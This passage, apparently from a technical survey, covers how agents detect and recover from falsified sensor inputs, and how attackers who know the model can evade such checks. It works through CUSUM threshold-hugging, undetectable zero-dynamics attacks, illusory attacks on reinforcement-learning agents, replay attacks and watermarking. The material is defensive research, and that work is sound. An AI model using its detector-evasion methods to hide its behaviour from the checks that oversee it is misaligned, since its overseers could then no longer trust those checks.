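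Their own system, DeLorean, first identifies which sensors are giving false readings. It flags a sensor as suspect when the quantities derived from it change by abnormally large amounts twice in a row. It then replaces only those quantities with predictions and keeps using the other sensors. The table compares the two methods in simulated vehicles. A mission counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination.

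| Types of sensor falsified | Success, all sensors dropped | Success, only suspects dropped | Added time, all dropped | Added time, only suspects dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 84% | 100% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

When all five types are false, both methods have to rely on predictions, and the difference disappears.

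### Rejecting surprising observations

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used a learned world model to select which observations to use at every step. Their paper, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Most of the experiments used DreamerV3, whose world model Domberg and Schildbach had used to monitor robots.

Before an observation $x$ arrives, the model uses the history $h$ to assign a probability $p$ to each possible situation $z$. The observation changes these probabilities to $q$. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

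$$\text{surprise} = \sum_z q(z \mid h, x)\,\ln\frac{q(z \mid h, x)}{p(z \mid h)}.$$

Suppose the model expects a clear road with 90% probability and an obstacle with 10%. If a camera image changes these probabilities to 5% and 95%, the surprise is about 2.0, but if the image changes them to 95% and 5%, the surprise is only about 0.02. In the simulators, surprise rose as the researchers added more noise.

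An agent with several sensors uses surprise to choose among them:

1. Blank out every sensor except one and calculate the surprise. Repeat this for each sensor.
2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting with all the sensors, blank them out one by one in that order, and calculate the surprise each time.
4. Act on the version with the lowest surprise.

With six sensors, this takes 12 calculations, whereas trying every combination would take 64. The shortcut usually scored about as well as the full search. The researchers also blanked out random sensors during training, so that a missing sensor would not itself count as unexpected input.

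Low surprise doesn't prove that a sensor is sound. A sensor that provides no information can look trustworthy because it barely changes the model's expectations. A real obstacle on the road also causes the same surprise as a false one, so the agent might drop the only camera that shows it. The designer can reduce both risks by listing sensors that the agent must always keep.

An agent with a single sensor must choose between the observation and its own prediction. For this choice, Zollicoffer and colleagues mainly used a different score. The model encodes and reconstructs the image, and the score is the average difference between the image and its reconstruction. If the score is less than 5 standard deviations above its normal average, the agent accepts the image. Otherwise the model cleans up the image and tests it again. If the image fails a second time, the agent rejects it and acts on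 the predicted state.

The agent keeps its memory of earlier events while it rejects images, and uses that memory to continue predicting. When it next accepts an image, it resets the memory so that accumulated prediction errors don't distort its view of the new image.

The researchers tested both methods in CARLA, a driving simulator. They also tested the method for several sensors in Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots have to reach targets without hitting hazards. They added random noise, glare, brightness changes and other distortions. In the tests with several sensors, up to five failed, but at least one always remained sound. As failures increased, the agent that selected its sensors generally scored highest, while an ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below. Delayed images reduced every agent's score.

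In the single-sensor driving test, rejecting bad images gave the highest scores for every type of distortion. Distorting a larger share of the images did more harm than making each distortion stronger, which is consistent with errors building up while the agent relies on predictions.

The researchers also tried two other rules for rejecting images. One was a classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise, and the other was the surprise measure. The table shows average driving scores with 75% of images distorted.

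| Rule for rejecting images | Gaussian noise | Colour fringes | Unstable brightness | Glare | Blocked view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |
| Surprise | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |

The classifier did better on blocked views and on the noise it had learned, but did badly on the rest. Surprise gave positive average scores throughout, though results varied widely between runs.

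A last experiment used Cosmos Predict 2.5, an NVIDIA model that continues a video by generating new frames. The researchers distorted 75% of a video of a robot arm pouring a drink. Rejecting bad frames raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810. The score measures how good the video looks, and no robot acted on the video.

### How long predictions remain useful

Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that an agent relying on predictions could take a cautious action such as pulling over. It has limited time to do so because its prediction error grows.

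The water-level example shows how fast. The level changes at random by an amount with variance 1 per step. If the agent's estimate starts with an error variance of $P_0$, its standard deviation after $n$ steps without a reading is

$$\sigma_n = \sqrt{P_0 + n}.$$

After 25 blind steps, the random changes contribute a standard deviation of 5. The filter's estimate also had an error variance of 1 at the start, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. If the operator can tolerate a standard deviation of 3, the agent has to stop relying on predictions after 8 steps.

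Errors in a moving vehicle's position can grow faster. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high, the estimated position is off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 22.5 metres after 30. According to a reply in a user forum for ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot program, a vehicle can estimate its position for only about 30 seconds without an outside reference (*Dead Reckoning Stops Early Due to EKF Failsafe*). ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe* therefore has a time limit. A drone that loses its satellite signal starts flying home on estimated positions, then lands when the time runs out.

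The prediction also has to start from data recorded before the corruption began. Dash and colleagues found that a gradual attack on satellite positioning could go unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds. They therefore store past states in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds and, after an alarm, discard the current window and use the previous one. In the water-level example, going back 15 steps uses up 15 of the 25 blind steps before the agent has responded.

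When the agent returns to real readings, it needs to recalculate what counts as a large mismatch. After 25 blind steps, a sound reading differs from the prediction with a variance of $26 + 2 = 28$, compared with the usual 4. If the agent kept a threshold of 6 units (three of the old standard deviations), it would reject about a quarter of sound readings, and each rejection would prolong the blind period.

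Using the new variance avoids this but makes the check much weaker. A reading 7 units away from the prediction scored 12.25 before and now scores 1.75. The agent should therefore look for agreement among several readings, or with another source, before it fully trusts the sensor again. PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)*, a guide to another autopilot, says the software uses a recovered satellite signal only when tests indicate it is trustworthy, and warns that the vehicle may jerk if its estimated position has drifted.

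### Checking before repeating an action

Reading data again is usually safe, but repeating an action can do harm. If an agent orders a payment and receives a timeout error, the bank may already have made the payment, so a second attempt could pay twice.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* uses its test, which returns true, false or unknown, to prevent this. After an unclear reply, the software waits briefly and runs the test. It repeats the action only if the result is false. If the result is unknown, it waits and tests again.

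Each request also has an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In the study, the key depends partly on the time, so the agent has to reuse the original key when it retries. If it calculated a new one, the server might treat the retry as a new order.

The researchers ran Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times in a simulated environment. One task was to create and activate a customer record, then send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. Each row of the table compares 25 runs per method.

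| Task and frequency of faults | Success, retry at once | Success, check first | Runs with duplicate actions, retry at once | Runs with duplicate actions, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
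| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Measuring only success rates would miss much of the problem. In the invoice task with frequent faults, retrying immediately produced the correct final state in 96% of runs but duplicated actions in 76%.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit over an ordinary agent, because the first method's instructions told the model to retry without checking and to omit the keys. In a separate test, the agent succeeded in about 58% of runs when it retried at once, 72% when it checked first and then retried, and 80% when it checked and never retried. The last two results are close, but they suggest that checking matters more than retrying.

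### The time available

A response is useful only if it takes effect before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, contains this rule. The estimates of all three times have to be realistic. The detection time should be close to the worst case, because a check that is fast enough on average will often be too late. The time to harm can be hard to determine. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when a hazardous event begins.

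Some checks fail this test no matter how quickly the agent responds, as with the Hopper robot that fell before any detector raised an alarm. In an example from *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023), the alarm came 16.5 seconds after one attack had made the system unsafe and 30.3 seconds after another had.

When the rule fails, the designer can lower the threshold to detect faults sooner, but this causes more false alarms. Slowing the agent down can also help. A robot that drives at half the speed takes twice as long to reach a wall and needs less distance to stop.

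A software agent can more simply hold back irreversible actions until the check is done. Suppose comparing a sales figure with the bank's records takes five minutes. If the supplier accepts cancellations for half an hour, the agent can place its order immediately and cancel it after an alarm. If the supplier ships at once, the agent should wait for the result, though it can continue with reversible work in the meantime, such as drafting a report. The drawback is that waiting delays every sound order by five minutes too.

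A flying drone can't just wait, because hovering also requires reliable sensor readings. Engineers can use the machine's inertia instead. Lu and colleagues describe a method that calculates how long a system is certain to stay within safe limits, whatever the attacker does, and schedules restarts within that time.

### When an attacker provokes the alarm

An attacker may want the alarm to go off. If an agent drops any input that looks wrong, the attacker can make it drop a useful input by making that input look wrong. If the agent stops and asks a person, the attacker can stall it. A reviewer who needs five minutes per alarm can handle 12 an hour, so an attacker who triggers 12 an hour leaves the reviewer no time for other alarms.

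The attacker gains most when the response harms the agent more than the corrupted input does. Software on the revised 737 MAX, for example, ignores two sensors when they disagree, so it loses both inputs when only one is false. A drone that ignores all its sensors after an alarm loses even more inputs.

Even ordinary wind can trigger a needless recovery. Dash and colleagues flew simulated drones in a moderate wind, with no attack, and compared DeLorean with three simpler ways of diagnosing an alarm. The simpler methods each started a needless recovery in three or four of 20 flights, and these recoveries delayed missions by more than 10% on average. DeLorean's separate diagnosis reduced needless recoveries to one in 20 flights and the delay to about 1%. A second check doesn't help if an attacker has corrupted the sensor, because both checks will then correctly raise an alarm.

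An attacker might also exploit the blind period by dazzling the camera and then showing a clear but false scene. The single-sensor method of Zollicoffer and colleagues might accept this scene because it looks like a normal image, even if it contradicts everything the agent saw before. The method's test for rejecting an image does not use the history, and the agent resets its memory when it accepts an image again. The published tests used random distortions and did not cover this attack.

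Graded responses limit what an attacker can gain from an alarm. The agent starts with a minor, reversible response and takes a stronger one only if the problem persists or independent evidence confirms it. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes how an aircraft that loses its radio link can first circle briefly to try to regain the signal, then take a longer-term action only if the loss continues. Similarly, a software agent can group repeated alarms about one source into a single case for a reviewer and keep working with its other sources.

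The response can also depend on how close the system is to danger. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) presents a controller that prioritizes performance when the system is far from its safety limit and switches to recovery as it gets closer. An alarm triggered deliberately by an attacker then causes little disruption when the system is safe. The researchers tested the controller in a simulated attack on a drone's motor and describe guaranteeing safety under sensor attacks as an open problem. False sensor readings could make the system appear farther from its limit than it is.

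The agent should recover without exposing itself to further attack. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) requires an interference-free route to a protected state, and another such route if an unexpected event diverts the system. For a drone, this would rule out flying home through the area where someone is falsifying its position.

The time taken by each stage of a graded response counts towards $t_{\text{respond}}$. If harm is 10 seconds away, detection takes 4 seconds, and an emergency stop takes 3 seconds, then the agent has to begin the stop less than 3 seconds after the alarm.

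## Attackers who know the model

No check can detect an attack if some normal course of events would have produced exactly the same inputs. Pasqualetti and colleagues write this condition as

$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for every time } t.$$

Here $y$ stands for the readings, $x_1$ for the true starting state and $u$ for everything the attacker changes. The right-hand side describes a system with no attack that started in another state, $x_2$. If the two sides are equal, the readings fit both explanations equally well. A monitor that flags them as an attack will then raise a false alarm whenever the system starts in $x_2$ and there is no attack.

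The corridor robot measures its position with a beacon and a laser, and its speed with a speedometer. If an attacker adds 5 metres to both position readings from the moment the robot is switched on, the readings are exactly those of an uncompromised robot that started 5 metres further along, so no calculation on these three inputs can reveal the attack.

### Why checks over time catch more

At any single moment, the robot can test only whether the beacon and the laser agree, so an attacker can set the speedometer to any value without causing a mismatch. Over several steps, the robot can also check whether the reported speed matches the change in position, which exposes a false speedometer reading. To stay hidden, the attacker now has to control two sensors instead of one and start early, because an extra 5 metres that appeared halfway along the corridor would look like an impossible jump.

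A check at a single moment also misses every attack on the physical process, because the sensor readings are still correct. If someone pushes the robot backwards, the beacon and the laser agree on its new position. A check over time detects movement that the commands would not produce.

Pasqualetti and colleagues give a formula for the number of components an attacker needs. Let $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ be the number of nonzero entries in a list, and let $A$ and $C$ describe how the state evolves and what the sensors measure, as before. An attack on $k$ components can escape every check over time if and only if

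$$\lVert (sI - A)x \rVert_0 + \lVert Cx \rVert_0 = k$$

for some number $s$ and some nonzero $x$. The $Cx$ term counts the sensors that the attacker must falsify, and the other term counts the parts of the process that the attacker must interfere with. For a check at a single moment, only the $Cx$ term applies. The smallest possible $k$ for the robot is then 1, compared with 2 for a check over time.

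Some attacks on the process leave no trace even over time. For example, if two water tanks sit on a scale that shows only their combined weight, an attacker who pumps water from one to the other can empty the first and flood the second without changing the reading. Control engineers call such hidden changes zero dynamics because their effect on the readings is zero. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an attack escapes every check over time exactly when it causes only changes of this kind. They designed one such attack that destabilises a simulated power grid and another that steals water from a reservoir in a simulated supply network.

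These proofs assume an exact model without noise. Noise helps the attacker, because attacks that are undetectable without it remain undetectable, and the attacker can also make changes that look like noise. *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Marelli, Sui and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack as strictly stealthy if it leaves all the statistics of the readings unchanged. No statistical test can detect such an attack. Most practical checks test only a few of these statistics, so a much cruder attack can get past them.

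### Staying just below the threshold

Murguia and Ruths calculated how far an attacker can mislead a Kalman filter without triggering any alarms. They assume the attacker knows the model, the filter, the commands and the check, and can read and replace every measurement. The attacker can therefore work out the filter's next prediction and send a reading at any chosen distance from it.

In the water-level example, the filter has a gain of 0.5 and its residuals have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2. A single-step test with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a threshold $\tau$ of 6.63 on the squared scale, so it raises an alarm when a reading is more than about 5.15 units from the prediction. The attacker sends readings that are always just under 5.15 units too high. The filter moves halfway towards each one, so the estimate rises at every step by

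$$\text{gain} \times \sigma \times \sqrt{\tau} = 0.5 \times 2 \times \sqrt{6.63} \approx 2.6 \text{ units}.$$

After ten steps the estimate is about 26 units too high. A pump controller set to hold the level at 50 will have drained the tank to about 24 by then.

A CUSUM that adds up squared scores reduces this drag but doesn't stop it. With an allowance $b$ of 1.5, the running total can't rise while every score is at most 1.5. The attacker therefore keeps each residual at $2\sqrt{1.5} \approx 2.45$ units, which moves the estimate by about 1.2 units per step. The attacker can also make one larger push at the start by using up the gap between the running total and the threshold. If the threshold is 10 and the total is zero, this push moves the estimate by 3.4 units.

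Lowering the allowance $b$ can't reduce the drag below 1 unit per step, because $b$ has to stay above 1, the average score of a sound input. The CUSUM used in factories limits the drag further because it keeps separate totals for upward and downward errors. With its allowance of half a standard deviation, the attacker can sustain a residual of only 1 unit, which moves the estimate by 0.5 units per step.

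Murguia and Ruths see an advantage in CUSUM because the attacker has to know the current running total, which the system never sends over the network. But the attacker needs it only for the initial push. An attacker who keeps every score at or below the allowance never raises the total, whatever it was when the attack began.

They compared the single-step test with the CUSUM in their simulated chemical reactor with three measurements, setting both for a 2% false-alarm rate. This gave the single-step test a threshold of 9.83 and the CUSUM an allowance of 6. In the long run, the upper limit on the error an attacker could cause was $\sqrt{9.83/6} = 1.28$ times as high with the single-step test. By the same formula, an allowance of 3.15 would raise this ratio to 1.77, but it would make the CUSUM more sensitive to mistakes in the model.

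The error levelled off because the reactor tends to return to its normal state. The water level does not, so the error grows for as long as the attack lasts. In a system that is unstable without constant correction, the error would grow faster and faster.

A different check could still catch these attacks by looking for a long run of residuals on the same side of zero or a long period without alarms. Both are very unusual in normal operation. If a check normally raises one false alarm per 100 steps, the chance of 500 steps without any is about 0.7%.

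A more careful attacker can make the residuals random, with exactly the right statistics. The estimate then no longer drifts steadily in one direction, but the estimate and the real water level wander independently, as if the filter were tracking a different tank. After 100 steps, they typically differ by about 14 units.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, used the same idea against agents that play games or control simulated robots. Earlier attacks usually limited how much each observation could change. An illusory attack instead limits how far the whole sequence of observations and actions can depart from what the agent normally experiences:

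$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability distribution of normal sequences, $\rho_\nu$ is the distribution under attack, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used earlier for surprise. This limit applies to every possible detector. If a detector flags a share $A$ of normal sequences and a share $D$ of attacked ones, then

$$A \ln\frac{A}{D} + (1-A)\ln\frac{1-A}{1-D} \le \varepsilon.$$

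When $\varepsilon$ is zero, $D$ must equal $A$, so the detector does no better than guessing. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1% per sequence, no detector can catch more than about 13% of the attacks.

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate a perfect illusory attack, with $\varepsilon = 0$, using a one-step game. The game starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. Out of 300 games, about 100 start in state 1 and 200 in state 2. An attacker who always shows the wrong state makes the agent fail every time, but the agent then sees state 1 in about 200 games instead of 100, which reveals the attack.

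The illusory attacker shows state 2 in all 100 games that start in state 1. In the 200 games that start in state 2, it randomly shows state 1 about half the time. The agent still sees state 1 in about 100 games and state 2 in about 200, as it would without an attack. But it sees the true state in only about 100 of the 300 games, so it chooses the wrong action in the other 200 or so.

The agent would notice the attack if it learned the result of each game. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the agent doesn't learn the results, because it calculates its own reward from observations that the attacker controls. An agent that later receives reliable information about its results has a defence that this analysis leaves out.

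They also tested four longer tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum, and controlling the simulated bodies HalfCheetah and Hopper. The perfect attack shows the agent a false starting position that is just as likely as the true one, then simulates what would follow from the agent's actions. A second version learned by trial and error to lower the agent's score while keeping the agent's observations consistent with one another. The ordinary attack was trained only to lower the score. The detector used a learned model and a CUSUM, and was set to flag about 3% of normal episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes flagged.

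| Task | Score without attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged the perfect attack about as often as normal play. The attack eliminated nearly all of the agent's score in CartPole but lowered it by only 29% in Hopper.

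The results for the learned attack are weaker evidence about detection in general, because the researchers tuned the attack to this detector's sensitivity. In HalfCheetah it triggered no alarms, while normal play triggered some, so a check for unusually predictable episodes might have caught it. Both illusory attacks also require an attacker who knows how the environment behaves and can replace everything the agent observes.

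Ten graduate students watched short clips of the pendulum and the cart and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They answered no for 34% of the normal clips and 32% of the clips with a learned illusory attack, but for more than 80% of the clips with ordinary attacks. Because only ten people took part and they rejected so many normal clips, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between normal and illusory clips.

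### Replayed readings and secret test signals

A replay attack takes much less effort because old readings from a steadily running machine are statistically identical to new ones (Ahmed et al., 2022, *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks*). Interest in these attacks grew after Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged industrial centrifuges.

In 2009 the engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small, secret random signal to the commands. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) calls this physical watermarking. Genuine readings contain the machine's response to the latest signal, which a recording lacks.

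Chow's vehicle equation shows how it works. Suppose the vehicle is cruising at a steady speed and an attacker plays back speeds from an earlier trip. The controller responds to the recording as it did the first time, so the commands match the readings and the residual looks normal. Now suppose the agent adds a new random number $w(k)$ to every command. The recording contains the response to the earlier trip's random numbers, $w'(k)$, so with a time step of 1 the residual becomes

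$$r(k+1) = \text{noise} + w'(k) - w(k).$$

If the noise and the random numbers each have a variance of 1, replaying the recording raises the residual's variance from 1 to 3. The average squared score also triples, so a CUSUM will soon raise an alarm.

The test signal makes control less precise. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and nothing to correct the disturbance, these random numbers would make the vehicle's speed wander by an extra 2.3 units (one standard deviation). Halving the numbers halves the wandering, but a replay then raises the residual's variance only to 1.5, so detection takes longer. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues) looks for the signal with the best trade-off, including when the operator doesn't know the system's parameters.

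An agent that often changes course may not need an extra signal. If a robot turns left while a recording shows it driving straight, the mismatch is obvious.

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that in a linear system, adding a test signal never makes an undetectable attack detectable, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal. This is compatible with the earlier result because the two concern different attackers. A replay attacker replaces the live readings, which removes the response to the test signal. The attacker in the proof knows the system completely and adds a carefully chosen error to the live readings, leaving the response intact.

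If the agent secretly moves the corridor robot forward by 2 centimetres, a replayed recording doesn't show the movement and fails the test. But an attacker who adds 5 metres to the live beacon and laser readings passes, because both false readings also move forward by 2 centimetres. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay is not the worst case. A test signal is still useful, because it forces the attacker to have live access and a good model instead of just a recording.

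The proof covers only signals that the defender adds to the system. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue more broadly that defenders should change their own behaviour to expose attackers who know the model. One option is to disguise the sensor readings. In a simple version, each sensor multiplies its reading by a secret factor that changes over time, and the agent divides by the same factor when the reading arrives.

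Suppose the factors are 1.25 for the beacon and 0.8 for the laser. If an attacker on the network adds 5 metres to both disguised readings, dividing each by its factor leaves errors of 4 metres and 6.25 metres, so the two readings no longer match. The disguise doesn't help if the attacker interferes with what the sensors measure, for example with a fake beacon, because the readings are then false before they are disguised.

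### Judging a check by the worst undetected harm

A check's detection rate is weak evidence of how well it will catch an attacker who adapts to it. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) launched several random attacks on the part of a room-sized water treatment plant that controls acidity. A test that accumulates residuals easily detected them all, which would give a detection rate of 100%, but none of these attacks was designed to avoid the check.

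Urbina and colleagues therefore propose another measure. The designer sets every check to the same average time between false alarms, then works out the greatest harm an attacker could do undetected. The best check allows the least harm. Repeating this for several false-alarm rates gives a curve for each check.

In the water-level filter, the CUSUM with separate upward and downward totals has a threshold of 5 and raises one false alarm per 465 steps. An attacker who stays undetected for 20 steps can move the estimate by at most 15 units, of which 5 come from using up the threshold and 10 from adding 0.5 per step. With a single-step test at the same false-alarm rate, the attacker can move it by about 61 units.

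The gap between the two tests widens when false alarms must be rarer. Reducing them from one per 100 steps to one per 100,000 raises the drag under the single-step test from 2.6 to 4.4 units per step. The sustained drag under a CUSUM stays the same because it depends only on the allowance, though the higher threshold permits a larger push at the start.

Urbina and colleagues found a similar advantage in their experiments for tests that accumulate residuals, although most of the earlier work they reviewed tested each residual separately. In the water plant, they kept a pump running after a command to switch it off and falsely reported that it was off, and only the test that accumulates residuals detected the attack. Models that included the commands and the hidden state of the system outperformed models that only extrapolated from past readings. The same undetected error can do more harm with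 one controller than with another. Avoiding detection was harder when attacking a pump or valve than when falsifying a sensor.

A fair comparison should also let the attacker trigger as many alarms as normal operation does. *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems* (Gualandi and Papadopoulos) studies such attacks. If an operator expects one false alarm per 100 steps and dismisses each one, the attacker can send one false reading of any size every 100 steps. In the water-level example, a reading 200 units too high would move the estimate by 100 units. An agent that discards every flagged reading prevents this, so the worst harm depends on how the agent responds to alarms as well as on the check itself.

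The worst case also changes as the system runs, because an error that is harmless in a half-empty tank can make a full one overflow. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues describe a monitor for this in *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021). It calculates every state the system could be in if a hidden attack were under way, then checks whether any of them could become unsafe within a set number of steps. In simulations of a chemical plant, it gave warnings before hidden attacks could do damage. Monitors that relied on the reported distance from danger could be misled, since a slow attack falsifies that distance.

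The same reasoning can show how often an agent needs an independent check. Suppose the tank overflows at 80 units and the estimate is 50. Ignoring random changes in the level, an attacker avoiding detection needs at least 12 steps to create a 30-unit error under the single-step test with a 1% false-alarm rate, and at least 50 steps under the CUSUM with two totals. Reading the level by hand every 40 steps would therefore be often enough with the CUSUM but not with the single-step test.

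A software agent can calculate its worst case in a similar way. Suppose it compares each day's sales with the bank's records and tolerates a difference of \$500, because some payments arrive late. An attacker could steal \$499 a day, or \$14,970 in 30 days, without triggering an alarm. Because differences from late payments cancel out over time while thefts add up, the agent could also raise an alarm when the total difference since the start of the month exceeded \$1,500. The attacker could then take no more than \$1,500 that month without detection.

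### Reducing what an attacker can hide

An attacker has fewer options when there is at least one source they cannot alter. In the corridor, protecting the beacon rules out every perfectly hidden attack on the other two sensors. The beacon's position readings over time also determine the robot's speed, so a false laser or speedometer reading would contradict them. Protecting only the speedometer would not help, because the attack that adds 5 metres to the beacon and laser readings does not change the speedometer reading.

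*Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) reports a similar result for a standard model of a power grid with 14 connection points. An attacker who falsifies as few as four measurements can evade a check that looks at a single moment. A check that looks at measurements over time always detects the false ones if the operator can exactly measure the electrical angle at one connection point or generator. If that angle measurement is noisy, the attacker could still hide small errors.

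Adding independent sources also helps, even if none is fully protected, because the attacker has to falsify more of them. A third position sensor on the robot would raise that number from two to three. In the water tank, a second, uncompromised sensor would expose the slow drag. Once the two sensors differ by an average of 2 units, the CUSUM with two totals raises an alarm after about ten steps on average.

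The extra source must not share a weakness with the others. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that when one network both predicts the future and chooses or scores actions, the two functions can fail together because they share data and internal representations. An attacker who exploits what they share could corrupt both the decision and the check. An attacker who falsifies several sources may also be able to make a sound source look like the faulty one.

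Unpredictable queries make it harder for an attacker to prepare false answers in advance. Suppose an attacker alters 5% of a shop's sales records, and the agent compares a few of the shop's records with the original receipts. If the attacker knows which records the agent will check, they will leave those unaltered. If the agent chooses at random, 14 comparisons have about a 51% chance of including an altered record, and 45 have about a 90% chance.

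An agent with permission to write to the database can also use a version of the secret test signal. It enters a dummy order for a random amount and checks that the sales total rises by exactly that much. If an attacker replays an old reply, the total will not include the dummy order. But an attacker who adds \$50,000 to the live total will pass this test, just as the attacker who added 5 metres to the robot's live readings did.

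Random queries also fail if the attacker keeps a complete false copy of the database and answers every question from it. Only a record the attacker doesn't control, such as the original receipts or the bank's statement, can then contradict the answers.
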